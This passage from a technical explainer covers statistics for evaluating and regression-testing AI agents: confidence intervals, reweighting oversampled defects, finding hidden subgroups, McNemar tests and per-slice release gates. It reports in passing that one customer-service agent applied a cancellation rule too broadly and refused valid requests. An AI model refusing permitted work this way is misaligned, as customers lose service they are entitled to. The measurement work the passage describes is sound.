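Perfect scores are just as uncertain. If a slice passes all its n cases, the Wilson lower limit is n/(n + 3.84). This is 81% for the 16 escalation cases in the ordering agent's suite, 44% for the three health cases and 21% for the single language-settings case. The interval estimates the pass rate on other inputs of the same kind, not on a second run of the same cases, and it applies only if the test cases resemble a random sample of those inputs.

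These formulas also assume that cases are independent. If a team runs 3 scenarios 10 times each, and the evaluator either always catches or always misses the defect in a given scenario, the 30 results carry no more information than 3 cases. A report should therefore also give the number of distinct scenarios, and base any interval on that number when repeated runs mostly agree.

Labelling can take a long time. For 20 classes with 29 cases each, a team needs 580 labelled cases. TRAIL's annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each trace, so at one case per trace the work would take 290 to 390 hours. Traces often contain several defects, which reduces the work for common classes, but the team may have to search separately for cases of a rare class.

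### Oversampling rare classes

Testers can write scenarios that provoke a rare defect, or pick out logged runs that are likely to contain it. The defect is then more common in the test set than in actual use, so the overall figures need reweighting.

Suppose an agent has handled 9,000 short conversations and 1,000 long ones. The team labels 500 of each and finds 10 defective short conversations and 100 defective long ones. The raw defect rate is 11%, but each labelled short conversation represents 18 real ones, and each long one represents only 2. The corrected rate is:

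(10 × 18 + 100 × 2) / 10,000 = 3.8%

A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have contained only about 20 defective long ones, a fifth as many. In this example, oversampling long conversations barely affects the precision of the overall rate, which has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points under either plan. Heavier oversampling would make the rate less precise. If the team labelled 950 long conversations and 50 short ones, the standard error would rise to about 1.8 points, because those 50 would have to represent 9,000 short conversations.

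Recall may need the same correction. If the evaluator caught 6 of the 10 defects in short conversations and 20 of the 100 in long ones, its recall would be 24% without the weights and 39% with them.

No correction to a class's recall is necessary if the testers selected cases only by their true class. Adding typical cases of one class changes its support but not the share that the evaluator detects. Precision does change, because it depends on how often the other classes occur. Opitz gives a formula for estimating it in a new setting:

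Precision = recall × share of the class / share of runs flagged as the class

The team can run the evaluator on new, unlabelled runs to find the share it flags, but still needs an estimate of the class's share of those runs. In the specimen table, "wrong tool" has a precision of 80%. If sound runs made up 95% of actual use, wrong-tool runs 3% and lost-context runs 2%, the evaluator would flag 3.4% of runs as "wrong tool", and precision for that class would fall to 58%. Precision from one setting cannot be used to calculate recall in another, which is a good reason to publish recall for every class.

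Both corrections fail if the added cases differ from real ones. Invented allergy scenarios may mention the allergy more plainly than customers would, in which case the evaluator's recall on them would be higher than its recall on real allergy cases.

### The worst of many classes

The more classes a report lists, the more likely it is that at least one result is misleading. If 20 independent classes each have a 95% interval, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses its class's true rate. A reader who looks only at the most striking result is likely to pick a misleading one.

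The hip-fracture results allow a rough check of this problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared sensitivity in nine subclasses with the overall sensitivity and found that two, subtle and cervical fractures, were significantly lower at p < 0.01. If all nine had the same sensitivity as the whole set and the tests were independent, at least one would reach this threshold about 9% of the time, and two or more about 0.3% of the time. These figures are approximate because some subclasses overlap, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for both results.

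A team can widen its intervals to account for the number of classes. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by that number, which leaves 0.25% per class when there are 20 classes. The team would then need 57 cases without a detection, instead of 29, to exclude a recall of 10% in one class. The correction is too strict for a class the team singled out in advance because a failure there would be dangerous. Repeating the comparison at every release causes further false alarms, which the section on tracking regressions covers.

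A worst-class score, the minimum recall over all classes, is appealing because it exposes a class with zero recall, but it is biased downwards when classes are small. Suppose an evaluator has a true recall of 80% on each of 20 classes, and each class has 10 cases. By chance, some classes will score above 80% and others below, and the minimum is the score of the unluckiest class. It will average about 55%, and in about half of all tests it will be 50% or less. With 100 cases per class, the average minimum is about 72%.

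This bias can make a useless repair look successful. A team that picks the class that scored 55%, changes the prompt and tests again should expect a score of about 80% even if the change did nothing. To avoid this, the team can identify the worst class on one half of the cases and measure its recall on the other half. The second measurement is unbiased for that class but uses half as many cases, so the method helps little when a class has only 10. With so few cases, a team can best treat the lowest recall as a reason to collect more cases of that class.

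### Finding classes that nobody labelled

All these methods need a list of classes, and none can reveal a group within a class where performance is poor. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups: labelling the data more fully, auditing errors and clustering.

In fuller labelling, experts list the subclasses in advance and label the test set accordingly. Only the test set needs the extra labels, so this takes much less work than relabelling the training data. The method can also show which subclasses have too few cases. It cannot find a subclass that the experts did not think of, and a list can become outdated, for example when a new treatment changes how X-rays look. In agent evaluation, Yang and colleagues added labels of this kind when they marked the root-cause files for each security flaw.

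In an error audit, a reviewer reads the system's mistakes and looks for something they share. The radiologist found the collapsed-lung patients without a chest drain this way. Labelling the drains throughout the test set was then essential, because a feature common among the errors may be just as common among the correct results.

An audit takes less work than labelling every conceivable subclass, but it depends on the reviewer recognising a pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues are particularly concerned about rare groups that are almost always misclassified. A reviewer could easily miss such a group. If a kind of defect occurs in 1% of runs, the formula behind the rule of three gives a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 runs contains no example of it. A reviewer has to read 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and a single example is unlikely to look like a pattern. Reading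 only the runs that the evaluator failed would be quicker, but it can't reveal a defect that the evaluator always passes.

Clustering automates part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the model's internal representation of each test image to divide the images of each class into two to five clusters. They selected a pair of clusters with very different error rates for a person to examine. In the collapsed-lung data, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a reviewer would probably have noticed the difference.

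Clustering worked badly on the limb X-rays. Metal hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, while degenerative joint disease appeared in 12% and 8% respectively. The clusters did not separate either group, even though the model was much weaker on the disease than on the hardware. Clustering can find a group only if its members lie close together in the model's representation, and a model that has not learned to recognise a subtle condition may not place cases of that condition together.

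Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested a more elaborate method on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. A general image model, separate from the classifier under test, converts each image into a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm then uses these numbers and the classifier's predictions to sort the images into 15 groups. Because the algorithm does not use the true labels, it can also sort new, unlabelled images. They formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another, so that they could not fit the groups to chance errors in the test set.

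They first tested the clustering method on a case where they knew the answer. They added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and made both more common on images with the disease so that the classifier would learn to rely on them. An analyst who knew only about the lines would have missed the much larger accuracy gaps that the tag caused. The clustering method had no information about either mark, but it found groups whose accuracy gaps matched the true ones.

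On unaltered chest X-rays, the method found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most were around 90%. Sorting the patients by 20 recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other illnesses, revealed no group with accuracy that low. Chance does not explain the gap between groups, because if the 22,281 test images were split into 15 equal groups that each had a true accuracy of 90%, the best and worst would typically differ by less than 3 points.

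The most extreme result came from the skin lesions, where accuracy was only 5% in a group of 738 images. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so the classifier must have called at least 680 of the 721 benign ones malignant. The low accuracy is partly a product of the method, because the algorithm groups images by the classifier's predictions as well as their appearance. When malignant lesions are rare, most of those that a classifier flags may be benign, so a group of flagged lesions can have low accuracy whatever they look like. Bissoto and colleagues found that the groups corresponded well to visual features such as the size and colour of the lesion, so these false alarms may also share an appearance, but confirming this would require looking at the images.

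A low-accuracy cluster is therefore a lead to investigate. The chest X-ray groups did not match any recorded attribute well, so a team would know the classifier was weak on some patients but could not yet describe them. Before adding such a group to the report as a class, reviewers need to define it in a way that others can apply, label its members by that definition, and measure recall on fresh cases.

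Both studies used medical images. A team clustering agent traces would have to choose how to represent each run, such as by the text of the conversation, the sequence of tool calls or the changes to stored data. Each choice limits what the team can find. The two allergy conversations described earlier, one with black coffee in the cart and one with a latte, end with the same exchange, so clustering on that exchange alone would group the safe order with the dangerous one.

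A slice can miss a behaviour even if it has a suitable name and a reasonable number of cases. Zhang and colleagues reintroduced two past faults into the current version of the ordering agent. The first made the filter for off-topic requests also reject questions about what the agent could do, yet all 11 of the suite's cases for this filter still passed. The second made the agent lose track of an item the customer had chosen in an earlier turn, and it did not change the result of any slice either. Adding a case for each fault would cover both in future, but the developers could write those cases only because the faults had already happened.

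## Tracking regressions by class

A per-class report describes one version of an agent. Developers also need to know whether a change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding code has broken something that used to work. Comparing the overall pass rates of two versions can miss a regression, because gains elsewhere may cancel it out. Comparing the versions class by class avoids this problem, but each class has few cases, so it is harder to tell a real loss from chance.

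### Counting the cases that flip

A team runs the current version and stores each case's result as a baseline, grouped by slice. It then runs the new version on the same cases. In each slice, it counts the losses (cases that passed before and now fail) and the gains (cases that failed before and now pass). If the losses exceed the gains by more than chance would explain, the team blocks the release or investigates the slice.

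The number of cases that flip between pass and fail matters as well as the change in the pass rate. Suppose two new versions each pass 10 fewer cases than the baseline on a suite of 400. The first fails 15 cases that the baseline passed and passes 5 that it failed, while the second has 60 such losses and 50 gains. Both pass rates fall by 2.5 points, but the evidence of a regression is much stronger for the first version.

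McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, measures this evidence. If both versions pass a case with the same probability p, the chance of a loss is p(1 − p) and the chance of a gain is (1 − p)p, which is the same. Chance alone therefore produces losses and gains equally often. With L losses and G gains, the test statistic is:

χ² = (L − G)² / (L + G)

If the versions are equally good, the test statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. It is 100/20 = 5.0 for the first version and 100/110 = 0.9 for the second, so only the first version's loss is significant at the 5% level.

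With few flips, an exact version of the test is better. It treats each flip as a coin toss and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) tested a shop's customer-service agent before and after removing its tool for exchanging delivered items. Of the fourteen test tasks that involved this tool, six passed before the removal and failed after it, and none changed from fail to pass. The probability that six coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%. For five tosses it is 6.3%, so a slice with five cases can never show a significant change at the 5% level if each case runs once.

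### Seven deliberate faults

The slice-based suite for the ordering agent needs no significance test, because it checks only the deterministic code around the language model. The company can run it on every change, because 225 of the 238 cases run in 2.4 seconds, while a single live conversation with the agent takes a median of 73 seconds. The baseline pass rate is 100% in each of the 19 slices that have cases, and the gate blocks any change that lowers the rate in any slice.

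Zhang and colleagues tested this gate by disabling seven components of the agent, one at a time. For each one, the table gives the number of failures in the slice written for that component and in the whole suite, calculated from the published rates and slice sizes.

| Disabled component | Failures in its own slice | Drop in own slice (points) | Failures in the whole suite | Drop in overall rate (points) |
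|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for escalating a request | 8 of 16 | 50.0 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Signals of what the customer wants | 5 of 20 | 25.0 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Defence scan of incoming messages | 12 of 19 | 63.2 | 12 | 5.0 |
| Filter for off-topic requests | 4 of 11 | 36.4 | 4 | 1.7 |
| Rewriting of the customer's words | 12 of 15 | 80.0 | 14 | 5.9 |
| Splitting of a request into parts | 10 of 11 | 90.9 | 14 | 5.9 |
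| Matching of words to menu items | 20 of 21 | 95.2 | 63 | 26.5 |

The defence scan shows how a large drop in one slice becomes a small one overall. Twelve failures are 63.2% of the 19 defence cases but only 5.0% of all 238. The first six faults lowered the overall rate by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the rate of their own slices by 25 to 91 points. (The paper's conclusion gives 3 to 8 points for the overall rate, which does not match these counts.)

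Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty component fails its own slice almost by definition, because they wrote the slice to check that component. The more informative result is that most other slices did not change. The defence fault and the off-topic fault each affected only their own slice, and the other four local faults each affected two or three.

The slice with the largest drop belonged to the disabled component in five of the seven tests. In the other two, it belonged to a component that depends on the disabled one. When the agent lost its signals of what the customer wants, 5 of the 20 cases for those signals failed, but so did 5 of the 6 cases for product knowledge. A developer who started with the worst slice would have looked in the wrong place. The menu fault changed results in nine slices at once, including all six allergen cases. A drop that wide suggests that a shared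 component has failed.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with the Starbucks Singapore menu and 16 new cases. Each fault lowered the score on its own slice by 50 to 100 points. They had checked in advance that each new slice dropped sharply under its matching fault, so these drops add little evidence that the slices detect faults. But in the new cases, six of the seven faults affected only their own slice, which supports the claim that the slices separate the components. They chose not to damage the code for safety checks and prices, so neither experiment shows whether the slices for those components would respond to faults in that code.

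### Does the overall rate hide these faults?

In Zhang and colleagues' suite, a gate that blocked any fall in the overall rate would have caught all seven faults, although the slices help to locate them. With a baseline of 100%, a single failing case lowers the overall rate to 99.6%, and no gain can offset it because no case was failing before. Zhang and colleagues describe these small drops as "masking" and argue that they are easily lost in the variation between runs, but they also say that their suite has no such variation.

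The total can still hide a fault if the gate allows small drops. A gate that ignored drops under 5 points would let through three of the six local faults. When the baseline is below 100%, gains elsewhere can also offset a fault and hide it, as with the invented evaluator that lost class D.

For a live agent, random variation is the most likely cause. Suppose an agent passes each case 90% of the time. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs of n cases is:

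√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n)

The standard error is 2.8 points for 238 cases and 9.7 points for 19. If the defence fault made such an agent fail 12 more cases, the overall pass rate would drop by 5.0 points, or 1.8 standard errors, which is not quite significant. The pass rate in the defence slice would drop by 63.2 points, or 6.5 standard errors. In general, when a fault affects only a slice of n cases, the drop measured in standard errors is √(N/n) times as large in that slice as in the whole suite of N cases. For the defence slice, this factor is 3.5.

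The noise is smaller if most cases always pass and a few always fail. In the calculator study, the open model's result changed on 8% of questions when the researchers repeated an identical run. At that rate, about 19 of 238 cases would change result by chance, and the overall pass rate would typically move by about 1.8 percentage points.

A fault that affects every slice equally is harder to detect in a single slice than in the total. If the pass rate fell by 5 points in every slice, the overall drop would still be 1.8 standard errors, but the drop in a slice of 19 cases would be only half a standard error. A team that watched only the slices could miss a general decline, so it needs to compare both the slices and the total.

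### Regressions that no slice caught

The ordering agent occasionally placed orders that customers had not confirmed. When the company fixed this, the agent began ignoring clear confirmations. The test suite missed this regression because it had no cases for tool choice.

Zhang and colleagues present this as a failure that an aggregate number cannot show, because the live judge's overall failure signal hardly changed. But if that signal came from the gate described earlier, averaging did not hide the regression. That gate does not use the judge's scores, so its per-class failure rates would not have revealed the regression either.

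They propose a test to check that an explicit confirmation leads to an order, and expect it to block every regression of this kind. The test would catch the regression if the code around the model had wrongly refused the order. But if the model itself failed to call the tool, a test suite that never runs the model could not detect the fault.

The two past faults that the suite missed, described in the previous section, raise the same concern. These were real faults, since Zhang and colleagues restored the exact code from before each fix. The suite covers other past faults only because developers wrote the tests together with the fixes, so there is no evidence yet that the slices catch regressions that nobody anticipated. The two misses are only weak evidence that they don't, since a suite that catches 70% of such regressions would still miss both 9% of the time.

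### Three verdicts for agents whose runs vary

A single run of each case is rarely enough to judge a live agent. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) runs each case many times and computes a confidence interval for its pass rate. The case passes if the whole interval is at or above a required rate, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise inconclusive. Suppose the required rate is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. After 200 runs, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, so the case passes.

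When AgentAssay compares two versions, it reports a regression only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as the minimum the team has set. If the drop is not significant, the new version passes only if the test had enough runs to detect a drop of that minimum size. After an inconclusive result, a person decides whether to release. These rules prevent a team from treating a small test as proof that nothing has changed.

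By Bhardwaj's formula, a team needs 215 runs of each version for a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. Doing this for each of 23 slices would take 4,945 runs of every new version. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, so each comparison would cost about $25,000 to $74,000. The same number of short conversations with a cheap model would cost about $14 at the price Yadav paid, about 0.3 cents per conversation.

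A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by stopping once the evidence is clear. After each run, the team updates a ratio: the probability of the results so far if the pass rate is 80%, divided by their probability if it is 90%. A success multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, and a failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1. If the team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, it declares a regression when the ratio reaches 18 and a pass when it falls to 0.105. An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs.

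In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, or 78% fewer. The agents passed every run, which is close to the best case for such a test. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, Bhardwaj expects the test to need 52% fewer runs.

### What the fingerprints detected

AgentAssay also compares how agents behave, whether or not they pass. It summarises each trace as a fingerprint of 14 numbers describing the mix of tools, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and cost. Hotelling's T², a standard statistical test, measures how far apart the average fingerprints of two versions are, relative to the normal variation between runs. The test could detect, for example, that an agent now takes twice as many steps to reach the same answers.

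Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints had a detection power of 86%, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests. But the pass rate was 100% throughout, so the pass/fail tests correctly reported no regression. Bhardwaj also says that experiments with deliberate regressions are still in preparation. The 86% is therefore the rate at which the test reported a difference in behaviour, not the share of known regressions it detected, and some of those differences may have been harmless or due to chance.

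Interpreting the 86% requires the false-alarm rate, which a team can measure by comparing pairs of batches of runs from the same version. If the test also reported a difference in most of those comparisons, it would be useless as a gate. The 86% figure is also uncertain, because a chart and part of the text give 79%.

The claim that the full system has 94% power without any new runs cannot apply to regressions in a new version because, as Bhardwaj notes, detecting them requires traces from that version. Stored traces can replace only the old version's runs.

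### When a missing tool raises the score

Yadav provides better evidence on live agents because the defects were known. Yadav inserted seven defects into an airline's customer-service agent from τ²-bench, such as a deleted rule, a missing tool and an instruction to transfer every customer to a human. The study compared the benchmark's suite of 50 hand-written tasks with a suite of 90 scenarios that a language model generated from the airline's policy. A suite counted as detecting a defect if its pass rate fell by more than 10 points and a 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. The generated suite detected only the transfer instruction, and the hand-written suite detected none of the defects.

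Most of the defects could not have lowered the pass rate enough to reach this threshold. A defect can directly lower the pass rate by at most the share of cases that involve the changed rule or tool and that passed before. Only three of the 50 hand-written tasks both involved the cancellation tool and passed before its removal, so removing it could directly lower the pass rate by at most 6 points. Of the five defects whose affected cases Yadav could identify in advance, four had a limit of 10 points or less in both suites. A team can calculate this limit from the baseline alone and find which rules and tools could break without the drop reaching its threshold.

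The table compares the change in the whole suite with the change in the affected cases alone. The exchange tool's row is for the shop's agent, and all other rows are for the airline's.

| Defect | Suite | Affected cases | Change in whole suite (points) | Change in affected cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation tool removed | Hand-written | 7 of 50 | +4 | −43 |
| Cancellation tool removed | Generated | 12 of 90 | −8 | −67 |
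| Exchange tool removed | Hand-written | 14 of 48 | +2 | −43 |
| Cancellation rule deleted | Hand-written | 13 of 50 | +6 | +31 |
| Policy rule reversed | Hand-written | 15 of 50 | −6 | −7 |
| Policy cut to its first 40% | Generated | 51 of 90 | −2 | −8 |
| Every customer transferred | Generated | 9 of 90 | −14 | −11 |

Removing the cancellation tool broke all three hand-written tasks that depended on it, yet the total rose from 25 to 27 passes because the other 43 tasks gained a net five. Removing the exchange tool eliminated six passes, but the other 34 tasks gained a net seven, so the total rose from 20 to 21.

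These gains were probably chance, since losing a tool is unlikely to help with unrelated requests. Each task ran only once, and results vary most when the pass rate is near 50%, as it was here. The interval for the shop's whole suite implies that about 21 of the 48 tasks changed result, with roughly 10 losses and 11 gains. Under McNemar's test, such a split is not a significant change, but the loss in the 14 affected tasks is significant.

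Deleting the cancellation rule may have improved the agent by accident. Yadav explains that the agent had been applying the rule too broadly and refusing valid requests. Without the rule, four more of the 13 affected tasks passed, but the rest of the suite had a net loss of one pass, so the total showed only a gain of three.

Yadav calls this improvement statistically significant, but the evidence is weak. The published interval is consistent with four gains and no losses, for which McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. Yadav computed the interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the observed results. If those results contain no losses, the resamples can't either, so the interval makes the result on a small slice look more certain than it is.

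Scoring only the affected cases clearly helped reveal the missing tools, but single runs exaggerated the drop in pass rate. Yadav ran the seven cancellation tasks three more times with each version. The agent without the tool passed none of its 21 runs, and the intact agent passed only 3, all on the same task. That is a drop of 14 percentage points, compared with 43 in the single runs. Scoring only the affected cases did not reveal the reversed rule or the shortened policy.

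Tracking regressions by class also did not help with the transfer instruction. The affected cases were those whose requirement or grading mentioned transfers, but the instruction changed how the agent treated every customer. In the shop, where none of the hand-written tasks involved transfers, the same instruction lowered the whole suite's pass rate by 17 points.

On the airline's hand-written tasks, the agent transferred customers in 84% of conversations, up from 36%, but passed one more task than before. Many of these tasks check only the final state of the database, so an agent that transfers the customer without changing anything can pass, like the do-nothing agent described earlier. On the generated scenarios, scores fell by 22 points when an LLM judge read the conversations, but by only 7 under the database checks. Counting transfers would have revealed the change immediately. This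 supports Bhardwaj's idea of tracking behaviour as well as results, although a person would still have to decide whether the extra transfers were wrong.

None of the generated suite's 90 scenarios tested the deleted cancellation rule, so the suite could not have detected that defect. The mix of scenarios also mattered a little. A set of 30 ordinary requests detected none of the seven defects, while random sets of 30 that included unusual and difficult requests detected a defect in 6 of 140 trials.

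### Finding the step that failed first

Teams can also track regressions by the step at which a run goes wrong. *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) divides an agent's work into planning, choosing a tool, setting its parameters, running it and writing the answer. Human annotators identified 195 failing steps in 150 traces. An LLM judge that examined only the final answer flagged 41% of them. Judging each step separately raised that share to 67%, and adding information about which steps depend on which raised it to 89%.

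The final-answer judge had low recall mostly because it examined just the answer and could detect an earlier failure only if that answer was visibly wrong. The rise from 67% to 89% is a fairer comparison because the judge and its rubrics were the same in both conditions.

Dependencies matter because 63% of the failing steps inherited their error from an earlier one. When a step fails, AgentEval checks the steps that feed into it. If any of them also failed, it attributes the failure to the one with the lowest score. Its attribution matched the annotators' choice 72% of the time, compared with 38% without the dependencies. The annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. With a similar map of the ordering agent's components, developers could have seen that product knowledge depends on the signals of what the customer wants, and that the fault might lie in those signals.

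AgentEval's regression check compares versions with a paired bootstrap test and blocks a release if a critical score drops. In simulated updates, its alerts had a precision of 88% and a recall of 94%. The abstract reports 23 regressions detected in a four-month pilot with three engineering teams, but the teams judged only 8 of those alerts genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false. Precision in the pilot was therefore 35% if only the genuine regressions count and 87% if the borderline ones count too.

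After a team in the pilot replaced a structured instruction with free text, an AgentEval alert reported a drop in the quality of the parameters for looking up a customer's account. Knowing where the regression was helped the team reverse the change within hours.

### Choosing which slices to rerun

Running every case after every change is expensive for agents that take many steps. *CASPER*, by Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), runs a few cases from each slice and uses the results to decide which slices to run in full. They tested it with a coding agent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. A search algorithm divided the problems into 52 or 60 slices, depending on the dataset. Within each slice, the traces were similar, and the agent had solved either nearly all of the problems or nearly none.

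CASPER runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version, or 52 to 208 of the 500 problems when there are 52 slices. It then uses the new traces and results to rank the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. Muse and colleagues report that this ranking found regressed slices sooner than a random order, the only alternative they tested. A high rank does not show what went wrong, because the algorithm groups problems by how the agent behaved and whether it succeeded, without naming a class.

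The full results show that a better total can coincide with losses in some slices.

| Change to the agent | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

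The last column probably overstates the number of real regressions, because one additional failure is enough for a slice to count as worse. The way the algorithm forms slices adds to the problem, because if the old version solved every problem in a slice, the new version can only match it or do worse. Suppose a slice contains ten such problems, and each has a 5% chance of failing when the same agent tries again. The slice would appear worse 40% of the time without any change to the agent. Running the old version twice would show how many slices get worse by chance.

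### False alarms across many slices

Testing each slice separately increases the number of false alarms. With 23 independent tests at the 5% level and no real change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 69%. A team that tests a new version every week would have to investigate false alarms in most weeks, and might start to ignore the alarms.

AgentAssay limits this risk with the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The correction compares the smallest p-value from the 23 tests with 5%/23, the next smallest with 5%/22, and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% and misses fewer regressions than the plain Bonferroni correction.

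The drawback is that regressions in small slices are harder to detect. The first slice must reach the 0.22% significance level, which takes at least ten losses and no gains. Eight of the ordering agent's 19 tested slices have fewer than ten cases, including those for safety checks, allergens and health rules. If the agent's results varied and each case ran once, no regression in those eight slices could trigger an alarm.

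A second round of runs is often a better solution. If a team retests each slice that raises an alarm, and blocks the release only if the second test is also significant, a false block requires two false alarms in a row. At the 5% level, this happens 0.25% of the time in a single slice and 5.6% of the time in at least one of 23 slices. The second test needs new runs of the old version too, since an unusually lucky baseline would otherwise distort both tests. Retesting also means missing more real regressions. If each test detects a regression 80% of the time, both will detect it only 64% of the time.

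Rerunning a slice until it passes is a different and dangerous procedure, because with the same test, a real regression would go undetected in at least one of three attempts 49% of the time. For a slice such as allergens, where one missed regression could harm someone, a team may prefer to investigate every loss and accept the false alarms.

### Baselines that preserve mistakes

A baseline records what the old version did, which may have been wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe their suite as a "drift detector", since a passing slice shows only that the behaviour matches the baseline. If the stored result for an order contained the wrong price, the gate would accept every version that repeated the error and block any that corrected it. Someone therefore has to check the expected results too, especially when a failure follows an intended change.

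A baseline can also be wrong by chance. Yadav's intact agent passed three cancellation tasks in the first run, but it failed two of them in all three later runs. A new version that failed those two tasks would have looked like a regression, even though the old version rarely passed them. Running each baseline case several times reduces this problem and shows which cases are too unstable to serve as evidence on their own.

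Updating the baseline after every release also lets small declines accumulate if the gate tolerates them. If a gate accepts drops of up to 2 points in a slice's rate and then stores the new rate as the baseline, ten releases could lower that rate by 20 points without the gate blocking any of them. Comparing each version with a fixed older release, as well as with the previous one, would expose the decline.
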